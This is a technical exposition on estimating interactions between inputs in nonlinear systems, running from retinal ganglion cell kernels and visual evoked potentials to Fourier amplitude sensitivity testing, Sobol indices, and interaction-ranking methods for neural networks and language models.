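The evidence for the X cell is less direct. Shapley and Victor did not report this test on it, and a change in its first-order kernel could come from the last term, in which a frequency interacts only with itself. They also compared responses to single sinusoids with responses to sums. In a Y cell, the contrast effect was much smaller with single sinusoids, so most of it depended on the other frequencies being present. The X cell they chose for the same comparison had little contrast effect to begin with. The idea that X and Y cells share one mechanism is therefore an inference from how similar the effects look.

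Shapley and Victor proposed a *contrast gain control*, a network that measures contrast over a wide area and adjusts the filter through which the ganglion cell receives its main signal. A single sandwich cannot reproduce this adjustment, because raising the contrast changes the size of its first-order kernel but not the shape. Saturation of the cell's output cannot explain it either. When they moved a high-contrast grating close to an X cell's null position, the response fell about tenfold but the kernel kept its high-contrast shape, so the shape depended on the pattern's contrast rather than on the size of the response.

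Measuring contrast requires a nonlinearity of even order, since reversing light and dark leaves the contrast the same. But in this model the network's output is nearly steady. It changes the filter's settings and contributes almost nothing at the sums and differences of the input frequencies, so the network can influence an X cell without producing a second-order response. *The Dynamics of the Cat Retinal X Cell Centre* (Victor, 1987) presents a later model that is also nonlinear by construction but still predicts nearly sinusoidal responses to single sinusoids.

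### Sinusoids compared with white noise

Victor compared the sum of sinusoids with white noise in 1979. Victor and Shapley report that the sinusoids were at least as efficient for measuring the first-order response of a system with as much intrinsic noise as the retina, and that the same signal-to-noise advantage applied to the nonlinear responses. Part of the reason is that the cell's noise spreads over every frequency, while the first- and second-order responses occupy only 72 of the 2,046 possible output frequencies up to the highest doubled one, so the analyst can ignore the rest. The sinusoids are also exactly uncorrelated over one 32.768-second repeat, whereas samples of white noise become uncorrelated only on average over a long recording.

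Researchers have since applied the method to other neurons. In *Nonlinear properties of medial entorhinal cortex neurons reveal frequency selectivity during multi-sinusoidal stimulation*, Magnani, Economo and colleagues (2014) used it to estimate second-order Volterra kernels for neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in representing space. At the membrane voltages typical of normal activity, the second-order response accounted for most of the nonlinearity they observed.

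One advantage of white noise is that it tests all frequencies in its range. Eight sinusoids sample the second-order kernel at only 64 points, and Victor and Shapley drew a smooth surface through them to estimate the rest. That works only if the kernel has no sharp features between the points. They checked this for retinal ganglion cells, but in another system, inputs at 3.9 and 7.8 Hz could miss a narrow resonance at 5.5 Hz.

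## Brain responses to two-state stimuli, and how coding changes the kernels

The contrast of a grating can take any value, so Victor and Shapley could drive it with sinusoids. Many inputs have only two states, such as whether a word is in a prompt. Miller and colleagues studied two-state inputs in human vision, using a screen on which two regions each switched between two patterns. They recorded the *visual evoked potential*, the electrical response that scalp electrodes pick up when an image changes.

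### Nine disks on a textured background

The screen showed a texture of random light and dark bars, divided into two regions, a set of nine disks and the background around them. The bars in each region were either horizontal or vertical, and every half second each region either kept its orientation or switched. In the baseline state, both regions were horizontal and the texture was uniform across the screen. When only one region was vertical, the disks stood out because their bars ran in a different direction from the background's. When both were vertical, the disks still stood out because their bars no longer lined up with the background's.

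The switching followed an *m-sequence*, a two-valued sequence that looks random but runs through every possible string of recent values before it repeats. This one had 2⁸ = 256 states, enough for every combination of the two regions over four successive steps. One pass took 128 seconds, and the experimenters recorded 840 seconds for each of two versions of the display, the second of which had a thin grey gap between each disk and the background. They expected a strong interaction between touching regions and a much weaker one across a gap, based on earlier work in which neighbouring regions flickered at different frequencies.

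They sorted the kernels into four groups: the constant, kernels that involve only the disks, kernels that involve only the background, and a *mutual group* of kernels of any order that involve both. If horizontal is coded as 0 and vertical as 1, the mutual group's contribution equals the interaction measured by a paired probe.

The experimenters then used the kernels to predict the response to a different stimulus, in which both regions alternated together once a second, and compared the prediction with separate recordings. Without the gap, the contributions of the disks and the background resembled each other and the measured response, but their sum was much too large. The mutual group was largely opposite to them, and adding it brought the total down to about the right size. With the gap, the mutual group was about a seventh as large, and the two single-region contributions added up to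 the measured response, roughly within the noise.

A negative interaction is consistent with the stimulus, because the disks are visible when either or both regions are vertical. This is a logical OR, which has an interaction of −1. Miller and colleagues suggest that differences in orientation and alignment may be similarly strong cues for separating a figure from its background. They present the experiment to illustrate their method and report neither the number of observers nor a significance test, so the factor of 7 is not a reliable effect size. The prediction of separately recorded responses is better evidence than a close fit to the original data would have been.

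### An exact polynomial without smoothness

Nothing in this analysis required the brain's response to be smooth. Let $a$ and $b$ be 0 or 1, and let $f$ be any function of them:

$$f(a,b) = f(0,0)(1-a)(1-b) + f(1,0)\,a(1-b) + f(0,1)(1-a)\,b + f(1,1)\,ab.$$

At each of the four settings, one of the products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the formula returns the right value. Multiplying out gives a polynomial whose coefficient on $ab$ is $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$, which is the interaction. The same construction works for $n$ inputs, with $2^n$ products. The factors in each product involve different inputs, so the polynomial can contain $abc$ but never $a^2b$.

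Squared terms are unnecessary because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. A Volterra term in $a^2b$ therefore adds to the coefficient on $ab$, and the diagonal of the second-order kernel merges with the first-order kernel. The pulse experiment can separate these two kernel components by using a second pulse height, which a two-state input does not have.

Two-state inputs also don't allow small changes. In a Volterra series, halving the input divides the second-order part of the response by four and the third-order part by eight, so the low orders dominate when the input is weak enough. A word is either present or absent, so it can't be scaled down in this way. The AND of 20 words has a single non-zero coefficient in this polynomial, and its order is 20. No general argument shows that the high-order coefficients are small for two-state inputs, so a tester has to measure them.

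Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, tested every combination of inputs for three models with about 20 inputs each. One model diagnosed breast cancer, and the other two were language models that rated the sentiment of text and answered multiple-choice questions. A few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients reproduced each model's outputs almost perfectly, and in nearly all cases low-order coefficients were enough for a good approximation. This is encouraging, but the finding is specific to those models and inputs. They point out that determining an arbitrary function requires testing all $2^n$ settings of its $n$ inputs.

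The result also depends on which two states the experimenter picks. Miller and colleagues simulated a system that filters two inputs, adds them to get $z$, and outputs $z^2/(z^2+k^2)$. The output accelerates when $z$ is small and levels off when $z$ is large. Suppose each input alone gives $z = 1$ and both together give $z = 2$. With $k = 10$, the single responses are 0.010 and the joint response is 0.038, an interaction of about +0.019. With $k = 0.1$, the responses are 0.990 and 0.998, an interaction of −0.983. Lowering $k$ from 10 to 0.1 has the same effect as making the stimulus a hundred times stronger. A weak and a strong version of one stimulus can therefore give interactions of opposite sign in the same system.

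### Two codes for the same function

The values 0 and 1 are only labels. Vision researchers have more often used −1 and +1, which changes every coefficient. Let $s = 2a - 1$ and $t = 2b - 1$, so that +1 means present and −1 means absent. The function "$a$ OR $b$" is then

$$a + b - ab \;=\; \tfrac34 + \tfrac14 s + \tfrac14 t - \tfrac14 st.$$

The zero–one coefficients on the left describe changes from the empty baseline, while the plus–minus coefficients on the right are averages. The output is 1 at three of the four settings, so the constant is 3/4. The coefficient on $s$ is half the average effect of adding $a$, and the coefficient on $st$ is a quarter of the interaction.

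With only two inputs, the pair coefficients in the two codings differ only by that factor of four. With a third input, a pair's coefficient can be zero in one coding and nonzero in the other. The three-way AND, $f = abc$, has no pair terms in 0/1 coding. In plus–minus coding, where $u = 2c - 1$, it becomes $(1+s)(1+t)(1+u)/8$, and all eight coefficients, including those of the three pairs, are 1/8.

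| Coefficient of the three-way AND | Zero–one, empty baseline | Zero–one, full baseline (1 = removed) | Plus–minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Each single input | 0 | −1 | 1/8 |
| Each pair | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| All three | 1 | −1 | 1/8 |

The pair coefficients are all correct. When $c$ is absent, $a$ and $b$ do not interact, and when $c$ is present their interaction is 1. The average is 1/2, and the pair coefficient in plus–minus coding is a quarter of that, or 1/8. So a tester who finds a non-zero pair coefficient in this coding can't conclude that the two inputs interact on their own, because a three-way effect may cause all of it.

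To convert in general, let $m_S$ be the zero–one coefficient on the product of the inputs in a set $S$, and $w_S$ the plus–minus coefficient. With $|S|$ for the number of inputs in $S$,

$$w_S = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m_T}{2^{|T|}}, \qquad m_S = 2^{|S|}\sum_{T \supseteq S} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,w_T.$$

Each sum runs over $S$ and every larger set that contains it, so higher-order coefficients in one code affect lower-order coefficients in the other, but not the reverse. If one code has no nonzero coefficients above a certain order, neither does the other, a result that Miller and colleagues credit to Yokota and Usui (1999). Some authors, including Miller and colleagues, write the non-baseline state as −1, which reverses the sign of every odd-order plus–minus coefficient.

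Recoding can't create or destroy an interaction between two inputs, although one of Miller and colleagues' examples might suggest otherwise. They note that a system whose output is $xy^2$ seems to depend on $x$ alone when the inputs are −1 and +1. This choice of levels hides the interaction because $y^2$ is always 1, so switching $y$ has no effect. Relabelling the same responses with 0 and 1 would not reveal an interaction either. If the stimulus levels themselves are 0 and 1, the output is $xy$, and both codes show the interaction.

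### The Möbius and Walsh–Fourier transforms

Mathematicians call the calculation of zero–one coefficients from responses the *Möbius transform*. If $f(T)$ is the response with exactly the inputs in $T$ present, then

$$m_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T).$$

For a pair this is the usual interaction, and for three inputs it is the third difference. Game theorists call the coefficients Harsanyi dividends, the extra value a group of players creates beyond what its smaller subgroups create. Kang and colleagues computed them for a language model that rated the review "Her acting never fails to impress". The words "never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative coefficient, and the pair had a large positive one. All the coefficients add up to the model's score of +0.98. Deleting "never" removes every term that contains it, and the score drops to −0.96.

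The plus–minus coefficients come from the *Walsh–Fourier transform*:

$$w_S = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{T} f(T) \prod_{i \in S} s_i(T),$$

where $s_i(T)$ is +1 if input $i$ is in $T$ and −1 otherwise. This is the Lee–Schetzen recipe for two-state inputs. *A Primer for the Walsh Transform* (2023) shows that the functions in this expansion are orthogonal (uncorrelated over all settings). The zero–one products do not have this property. *Unification of Signal Transform Theory* (2026) draws the same contrast between the Walsh–Hadamard transform, another name for Walsh–Fourier, and the *arithmetic transform*, a name for the zero–one version in the design of digital circuits.

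Zero–one coefficients, like Volterra kernels, describe effects relative to a baseline, while plus–minus coefficients, like Wiener kernels, are averages that include higher-order effects. For the function $ab - 4abc$, the interaction of $a$ and $b$ is +1 from the empty baseline and −1 on average. The earlier Wiener example changed sign in a similar way as the noise grew stronger. Miller and colleagues trace the averaging in Wiener kernels and in plus–minus coefficients to the same grouping of Volterra terms. Under symmetric random input, a term correlates with the same term multiplied by a squared input, and in plus–minus coding the two merge because the square is always 1.

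The coding also affects the error from dropping high-order terms. Without its third-order term, the zero–one expansion of the three-way AND is zero everywhere. This is exact near the baseline, at the seven settings with at most two inputs present, but off by 1 when all three are present, so the mean squared error is 1/8. The plus–minus expansion without its third-order term is off by 1/8 at every setting. Its mean squared error is 1/64, the lowest of any second-order approximation.

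The probability $p$ that each input is present is the counterpart of the noise's strength. The average interaction of $a$ and $b$ in the three-way AND is $p$, so it equals 1/2 when the inputs are present half the time and approaches 0, its value under zero–one coding, as they become rare. But weakening a continuous signal shrinks the high-order effects themselves, whereas making words rarer only makes the relevant combinations rarer, and the effect is still 1 when all three words occur together.

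The parallel also fails because both expansions always exist for two-state inputs. Both are finite, and each can be computed exactly from the other. The rectifier in the cat's retina, by contrast, has no second-order Volterra kernel at its corner, although its average response to noise is well defined.

### Interpretation and noise

Miller and colleagues prefer zero–one coding because it makes individual kernels interpretable. A term contributes only when all its inputs are present, so the response to a few inputs is the sum of the coefficients for those inputs and their combinations. In plus–minus coding, every non-zero term adds to or subtracts from every response. For example, the OR function's output of 0 for no inputs takes four terms: 3/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4. In one of their simulations, the first input came on one step before the second, and the plus–minus mutual group began to respond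 as soon as the first came on, when there was nothing yet for it to interact with.

In the brain recordings, too, both codes predicted the full response equally well. But with plus–minus coding, the term that was supposed to be constant rose and fell within each step, the background seemed to contribute nothing even while it was alternating, and the gap reduced the mutual group by only about half.

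The reduction was sevenfold in zero–one coding but twofold in plus–minus coding. By the conversion formula, the plus–minus coefficients in the mutual group depend only on the zero–one coefficients in that group, so if all the zero–one coefficients had fallen sevenfold, the plus–minus ones would have too. Either the zero–one coefficients fell unequally, or noise made up part of what remained. The sevenfold reduction is the relevant one for the interaction in the alternating display, because the zero–one prediction for that display uses only the combinations that occur in it. The plus–minus figure also mixes in all the combinations that don't occur there.

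The argument for plus–minus coding is that noise in the responses produces smaller errors in its coefficients. Suppose each response carries an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. A zero–one coefficient of order $k$ adds and subtracts $2^k$ responses, so its error is $2^{k/2}\sigma$, or $2\sigma$ for a pair and $4\sigma$ for a set of four. A plus–minus coefficient averages over all $2^n$ settings, so its error is $\sigma/2^{n/2}$ at every order.

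These figures overstate the advantage for any one pair. With eight inputs there are 256 settings. Measuring each setting once and multiplying the plus–minus pair coefficient by four gives an interaction with an error of $\sigma/4$. Repeating each of a paired probe's four settings 64 times takes the same number of responses and gives the same error. But the 256 responses from the full set of settings cover all 28 pairs, while measuring every pair from the empty baseline takes 37 settings, or 2,368 responses at 64 repeats each. However, the full set only gives each pair's interaction averaged over the other six inputs.

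Miller and colleagues add that noise falls only if the analyst can drop some coefficients, because adding them all back together returns the original noisy responses. In a simulated system with no effects above second order, the prediction error was 0.1 with all the kernels and 0.082 with only the constant and the first two orders. A longer test sequence reduced it to 0.032. The reduction was about the same in either code, as expected, because a least-squares fit up to second order gives the same function however the inputs are labeled.

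An analyst can therefore estimate coefficients in one code and interpret them in the other. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models, and reports that the same group's earlier Möbius algorithm failed in practice because of noise. The code does matter for methods that search for a few large coefficients. The three-way AND has one non-zero coefficient in zero–one coding and eight in plus–minus coding. The parity of three inputs, with an output of 0 or 1, has seven in zero–one coding and two in plus–minus coding.

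### Probing more slowly than the system responds

The experiment changed the stimulus only every half second, although the brain responds to a change of image well within that time. Miller and colleagues call this *slow stimulation* and used it to shorten the measurement. For a system with a memory of one second and a resolution of 10 milliseconds, they estimate about 170,000 third-order kernel values, which would take about half an hour to measure even without noise. Fourth-order interactions would take 12 hours. Longer steps leave far fewer combinations to test, and the kernels still predict the response to any stimulus that changes equally slowly, but a single effect can then appear in several kernels.

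The demonstration simulates a system with only one interaction, between the current input and the input four samples earlier. The stimulus can change only every ten samples. During a single "on" step, both interacting inputs are on for six of the ten samples, so even a lone step produces part of the effect. The analysis assigns that part to a kernel for one step by itself, which makes it look like a response to a single input. When two successive steps are on, both interacting inputs are on for 16 samples, four more than two lone steps would give, and the analysis assigns the effect of the extra four to a separate kernel for neighbouring steps.

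Plus–minus coding makes this worse. Two moments within the same step have the same value, so their product is always 1, and the first part of the effect ends up in the constant. The constant then varies during each step, even though the real system gives a steady output for a steady input. Miller and colleagues think this is the likely source of the spurious peaks in their plus–minus analysis of the brain recordings.

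They partly remedy this by using zero–one coding and interpreting whole groups of kernels. Slow stimulation may move an effect from one mutual kernel to another, but the effect stays in the mutual group, and an effect of the disks alone stays in the disks' group. Another option is to flash the stimulus for one sample at the start of each step and return to the baseline for the rest of the step. This avoids the splitting, but the resulting kernels predict only responses to flashes.

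The size of the pieces a tester masks in a prompt raises the same problem. Suppose a model responds to two particular words four places apart, and the tester masks whole ten-word sentences. If the pair is equally likely to start at any place in a sentence, both words fall in the same sentence six times in ten, and their interaction looks like the effect of that sentence alone. The other four times, it looks like an interaction between neighbouring sentences.

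## Computer models probed by giving each input its own frequency

Victor and Shapley used inputs that flickered over time, but multi-tone probing also works on a system whose input doesn't vary over time, such as a program that takes a list of numbers and returns one number. In 1973, R. I. Cukier and colleagues introduced the *Fourier amplitude sensitivity test* (FAST), which applies this approach to models of coupled chemical reactions. Chemists often know the rate coefficients in such models only roughly, and FAST estimates how much each uncertain coefficient contributes to the uncertainty in the model's prediction.

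### A curve through the inputs

Each input $x_i$ gets its own integer frequency $\omega_i$, and all the inputs move together along a curve:

$$x_i(s) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arcsin\big(\sin(\omega_i s + \varphi_i)\big).$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 to $2\pi$, and $\varphi_i$ is a starting phase. The arcsine turns the sine wave into a zigzag that rises and falls at constant speed, so the input spends equal time in every part of its range. A plain sine wave would spend more time near its highest and lowest values. The formula gives values between 0 and 1, which the tester rescales to the range of interest.

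The tester chooses $N$ equally spaced values of $s$, runs the model once at each, and computes the spectrum of the $N$ outputs as if they had been recorded over time. But $s$ only labels the runs, and nothing carries over between them, so they can happen in any order or all at once on different machines.

If the output depended on $x_i$ alone, it would go through $\omega_i$ identical cycles in one circuit, so its spectrum would have lines only at $\omega_i$ and its multiples, the *harmonics*. An interaction between $x_i$ and $x_j$ adds lines at $p\omega_i + q\omega_j$, where $p$ and $q$ are non-zero whole numbers of either sign. The *first-order index* of $x_i$ is the share of the output's variance at the first $M$ harmonics of its frequency:

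$$S_i \approx \frac{\sum_{q=1}^{M}\big(A_{q\omega_i}^2 + B_{q\omega_i}^2\big)}{\sum_{k\ge1}\big(A_k^2 + B_k^2\big)},$$

where $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the averages of the output multiplied by $\cos ks$ and $\sin ks$. The usual choice is $M = 4$. One sweep gives the first-order index of every input.

The eight frequencies in the cat experiments had sums and differences that never coincided, but no set of whole numbers can keep all its harmonics apart. Inputs at frequencies 3 and 7, for example, both have a harmonic at 21. The practical aim is to choose frequencies that overlap only at high harmonics that carry little power. Sampling creates further overlaps. Tissot shows in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis using harmonic analysis* that $N$ equally spaced runs cannot separate two combinations whose frequencies differ by a multiple of $N$. With 1,000 runs, a frequency of 1,005 looks the same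 as a frequency of 5.

### Dividing the variance among inputs and pairs

The quantities that FAST estimates come from the *Sobol decomposition*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. It writes the model as a constant, plus a function of each input, plus a function of each pair, and so on:

$$f = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \cdots$$

Each term must average to zero over any one of its own inputs. If the inputs are independent, this makes the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of that variance from $f_i$, and the pair index $S_{ij}$ is the share from $f_{ij}$. The *total index* $S_{Ti}$ is the sum of the shares from every term that contains $x_i$. For inputs with two equally likely values, each term's variance is the square of its Walsh–Fourier coefficient.

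Squaring loses the sign of an interaction. The AND and OR of two inputs have interactions of opposite sign, but when each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, both functions get a third of their variance from each input and a third from the pair. A tester who has only the indices can't tell whether both inputs are required or either one is enough.

### The Ishigami function

A standard test case for these methods, which Pujol, in *fast99*, uses for an implementation in the programming language R, is the Ishigami function:

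$$f = \sin x_1 + 7\sin^2 x_2 + 0.1\,x_3^4 \sin x_1,$$

with the three inputs independent and uniform on $(-\pi, \pi)$. The average of $x_3^4$ over this range is $\pi^4/5$, or about 19.48. Splitting $x_3^4$ into its average and the remainder gives the Sobol terms:

$$f = 3.5 + 2.95\sin x_1 - 3.5\cos 2x_2 + 0.1\,(x_3^4 - 19.48)\sin x_1.$$

The function has no term in $x_3$ alone, because $\sin x_1$ averages to zero.

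| Term | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone | 4.35 | 31.4% |
| $x_2$ alone | 6.13 | 44.2% |
| $x_3$ alone | 0 | 0% |
| $x_1$ with $x_3$ | 3.37 | 24.4% |

Changing $x_3$ alone by any amount from a baseline with $x_1 = 0$ has no effect on the output, because the $x_3$ term is multiplied by $\sin x_1$, which is zero. A paired probe that moves $x_1$ from 0 to $\pi/2$ and $x_3$ from 0 to $\pi$ detects the interaction. Excluding the contribution of $x_2$, which is the same in all four runs, the output is 10.74 when both inputs move, 1 when only $x_1$ moves, 0 when only $x_3$ moves and 0 when neither moves. The interaction is 9.74.

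The single probe would have detected the effect of $x_3$ from a different baseline. At $x_1 = \pi/2$, moving $x_3$ alone changes the output by the same 9.74. Changing the baseline does not help the first-order index, because the effects of $x_3$ at positive and negative values of $x_1$ cancel in the average, as the effects of each input do for parity.

The sweep turns these terms into lines in the output's spectrum. As $x_2$ zigzags across its range, $\sin^2 x_2$ becomes a pure sinusoid at four times its frequency, so all of the variance due to $x_2$ is at $4\omega_2$. Setting $M = 4$ is just enough for FAST to include this line, and with $M = 3$ the method would give the most important input an index of zero. The variance due to $x_1$ alone falls at odd harmonics of $\omega_1$, and the first four harmonics contain 98% of it. The interaction falls at odd multiples of $\omega_1$ plus or minus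 even multiples of $\omega_3$, and no line appears at any multiple of $\omega_3$ alone.

### Total effects, and the difficulty with pairs

To pick up an input like $x_3$, Andrea Saltelli, Stefano Tarantola and Karen Chan extended FAST in 1999 to estimate total indices. Their method makes a separate sweep for each input. The input under test gets a high frequency and all the others get low ones, so effects that involve the tested input land high in the spectrum and the rest land low. The total index is what remains after subtracting the low part:

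$$S_{Ti} \approx 1 - \frac{\sum_{k \le \omega_i/2}\big(A_k^2 + B_k^2\big)}{\sum_{k\ge1}\big(A_k^2 + B_k^2\big)}.$$

With three inputs and 1,000 runs per sweep, SALib, a Python library for sensitivity analysis, gives the tested input a frequency of 124 and the others 1 and 15. The first four harmonics of 15 go up to 60, just below the dividing line at 62. When $x_3$ of the Ishigami function is the tested input, $x_1$ produces lines mainly at 1 and 3, and $x_2$ produces its line at 60. The interaction produces lines such as 247 and 249, on either side of $2 \times 124$. The lines above 62 add up to about 24% of the variance, which is the correct total index for $x_3$, whose first-order index is zero.

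Removing the lines beside the harmonics changes the index. *Sensitivity analysis-guided model reduction of a mathematical model of pembrolizumab therapy* (2025) prints a formula that subtracts the power at every frequency except the harmonics of $\omega_i$. That also subtracts the lines at 247 and 249, so the result is the first-order index again, which would be zero for $x_3$.

A total index of 24% shows that $x_3$ takes part in some interaction but doesn't identify its partner. Too many combinations share the same line positions for those positions to identify it in practice, though they could in principle. With ten inputs and 1,000 runs per sweep, SALib's low frequencies are 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 11, 13 and 15. A line at $124 + 4$ could come from the input at 4, the second harmonic of the input at 2, or the fourth harmonic of the input at 1.

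The frequencies can be chosen for pairs from the start, but this takes many model runs. Victor and Shapley needed only a sum and a difference for each pair, but an arbitrary model can respond at four harmonics of each input. That makes 32 combinations per pair, or 1,440 for the 45 pairs of ten inputs, before any three-way terms. FAST had been used for almost forty years, mainly for first-order effects, when *Understanding and comparisons of different sampling approaches* (Xu and Gertner, 2011) addressed how to estimate specific interactions. Tissot later estimated pair indices for a test function of 30 inputs, using up to $2^{19}$ runs, about half a million. The strongest pair in that function accounts for only about 4% of the variance, so the number of runs is partly due to the small effects.

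Estimating only total indices takes far less computation. *A virtual cohort framework with applications to adoptive cell therapy*, which models a treatment for bladder cancer, used two resamplings, each with 1,977 parameter combinations, for a model with 11 parameters.

### What correlated inputs do

FAST assumes that the inputs are independent, as *Sensitivity analysis by Fourier decomposition*, part of the documentation for the OpenTURNS software library, states. The sweep enforces this because two zigzags at different frequencies visit nearly every combination of values equally often. *Analysis of Hepatic Lipid Metabolism Model*, which applies FAST to a model of fat processing in the liver, reports that the correlations between its swept parameters were about 0.001 or smaller.

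This assumption is often reasonable for uncertain rate coefficients, but less so for the features in a dataset. If a model predicts a health risk from height and weight, the sweep will include people two metres tall who weigh 40 kilograms. The indices then depend partly on how the model behaves for kinds of people absent from its training data, and that behaviour may have little to do with its predictions for real patients.

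The alternative is to compute the averages under the real, correlated distribution, but then the decomposition breaks down. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both inputs have mean zero and variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. The function plainly has no interaction. But knowing $x_1$ now gives information about $x_2$, so the average output at a given $x_1$ is $(1+\rho)x_1$ instead of $x_1$. Each first-order effect counts part of the other input's effect as its own, and the two first-order shares add up to $1 + \rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 150% of the variance. Subtracting these inflated effects from the function leaves a spurious pair term:

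$$x_1 + x_2 - (1+\rho)x_1 - (1+\rho)x_2 = -\rho\,(x_1 + x_2).$$

Its standard deviation is $\rho$ times that of the whole output when $\rho$ is positive. An analyst who used this formula would report a substantial interaction in a function that only adds. A paired probe of the same function returns exactly zero, because it compares four outputs and does not use the input distribution. Like the sweep, though, it can test combinations of inputs that never occur.

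### A factorial decomposition of neural networks

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of decomposition to neural networks, without the frequencies. The method divides the range of each input into a few bins and fits a *surrogate*, a simpler function that describes the network's responses. The surrogate is the sum of a constant, a table of effects for each input and a table for each pair of inputs. The method fits all the tables together, by least squares, to the network's outputs on a sample of data. It then shifts the tables so that every row and column of a pair's table sums to zero, and takes the root-mean-square of that table's entries as the strength of the interaction, which estimates the square root of the pair's variance in the Sobol decomposition.

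ORACLE was tested on networks trained on three datasets: an artificial dataset with five two-state inputs, a five-input dataset of noise measurements from an aircraft wing section, and kin8nm, a nonlinear regression benchmark with eight inputs. Two further tests used networks whose inputs were eight numbers summarizing the internal features of either the image classifier ResNet-18 or the language model BERT. ORACLE was compared with five methods based on Shapley values, which generally average a pair's interaction over sampled subsets of the other inputs.

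The main score, NDCG@5, measures how well a method's ranking of pairs recovers the five strongest pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the scores with their 95% intervals.

| Inputs to the network | Pairs | ORACLE | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, two-state | 10 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) |
| Wing noise | 10 | 0.91 (0.69–1.00) | 0.80 (0.59–1.00) |
| kin8nm | 28 | 0.99 (0.93–1.00) | 0.94 (0.70–1.00) |
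| ResNet-18 features | 28 | 0.72 (0.56–0.88) | 0.93 (0.78–1.00) |
| BERT features | 28 | 0.81 (0.62–1.00) | 0.96 (0.80–1.00) |

Kim and colleagues write that ORACLE's intervals on the wing data stay above those of its competitors, but the intervals they report overlap heavily. The advantage is suggestive at most, and any list of five pairs contains half of the ten. The number of bins matters about as much as the choice of method. On the wing data, the score was 0.91 with three bins per input, 0.98 with five, 0.88 with seven and 0.85 with nine. A surrogate for five inputs has 181 free coefficients with five bins per input and 681 with nine, so the finer tables leave little data for each cell.

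The reference ranking favours ORACLE because it comes from the same kind of decomposition that ORACLE fits, while Shapley methods weight the settings of the other inputs differently. ORACLE's losses on the image and text features are therefore stronger evidence against it. Kim and colleagues attribute these losses to the features, which mix many meanings in each number, so the response varies too much within a bin for one constant to describe it. The tests also provide little evidence about individual words or image patches, since the inputs were summary numbers and the tester masked nothing.

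Kim and colleagues prove that ORACLE recovers every pair coefficient exactly on a design like that of the artificial data. Its ranking on these data was perfect, but its overlap with the reference on the location of the strongest interactions was zero. The interactions have the form $\gamma x_j x_k$ with inputs of −1 and +1, so they have the same size at all four settings. There is therefore no strongest location to find, and the score depends on how small errors break the tie. Kim and colleagues instead attribute the zero overlap to interactions being concentrated at a few settings, which contradicts their own formula.

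Correlation between inputs also affects the reference interactions, which Kim and colleagues define by subtracting averages taken under the data's own distribution. The same subtraction produced the spurious term in $x_1 + x_2$. In proving that the terms are uncorrelated, they take the average of one input's effect, given another input, to be zero, which is true for independent inputs but not in general. In the wing data, for example, one of the five inputs, the thickness of the slowed air layer on the wing's upper side, depends on another, the wing's angle.

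This may be why a simpler method scored 0.99 on those data and the full one scored 0.91. The simpler method took one pair of inputs at a time, averaged the network's outputs in each cell of the pair's grid and subtracted the averages for the single inputs. Almost the same averages define the reference, so any spurious interaction in the reference would also appear in the simpler method's results. A joint fit can attribute an additive effect to the right input, but it then scores lower because it disagrees with the reference.

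### Sweeping a word

FAST also appears in papers that involve neural networks. *Analysis of three dimensional potential problems in non-homogeneous media* (2020) describes the extended version in a study of networks that solve physical equations, and *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) describes FAST in a review whose case study is the classification of handwritten digits. Both subjects have numerical inputs, such as the brightness of a pixel, that a sweep can raise and lower, unlike the words in a prompt.

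One way round this is to number the candidate words for a position from 1 to 1,000 and sweep through the list. The first-order index is the same share of variance in any order, but the order determines which harmonics contain that variance. If neighbouring words have similar effects, the response changes gradually along the list and the first few harmonics contain most of the variance. Alphabetical order puts "good" near "goose", so the response jumps at almost every step and its power spreads to high harmonics. FAST doesn't count these harmonics, and they overlap with the lines of other inputs. Tissot's convergence results also apply to smooth functions.

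A tester with access to a model's internals could instead vary the input continuously between the vectors that represent two words. But the points between those vectors don't correspond to any word, and the test no longer treats the model as a black box.

The remaining option is to make each word present for half of each cycle and absent for the rest. Each input is then a square wave, and its first four harmonics contain 90% of its variance. The product of two such words has only 81% of its variance in combinations of their first four harmonics. The sweep therefore spreads a two-word interaction over infinitely many sums and differences of the words' harmonic frequencies, whereas a single Walsh–Fourier coefficient would capture all of it.

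Long prompts are a further obstacle. For a prompt of 100 words, SALib needs 6,337 runs per sweep to give each of the 99 untested words its own low frequency, or 633,700 runs for all 100 sweeps. With 1,000 runs per sweep, it shares 15 frequencies among the 99 words. Because its code gives every input in a sweep the same phase, words with the same frequency appear and disappear together. A paired probe of all 4,950 pairs from one baseline takes 5,051 runs and identifies which words interact with each other, but it describes their interactions only at that baseline.

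## Image classifiers, whose second derivatives are often zero

Unlike a word in a prompt, a pixel's brightness can change by any amount, so a tester can make the two changes in a paired probe as small as they like. Dividing the interaction by the product of two very small changes gives the mixed second derivative, which is twice the off-diagonal entry of the second-order Volterra kernel at that baseline. For many image classifiers, the table of all second derivatives, called the *Hessian*, is all zeros at almost every image.

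### A crease instead of a curve

The zeros come from the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. Popular families of image classifiers such as ResNet and VGG use no other activation function. Between ReLUs, the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by fixed weights, so the whole network is *piecewise linear*. The space of possible images divides into regions, and within each region the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixels. A weighted sum has no interactions, so if all four responses in a paired probe come from the same region, the interaction is exactly zero.

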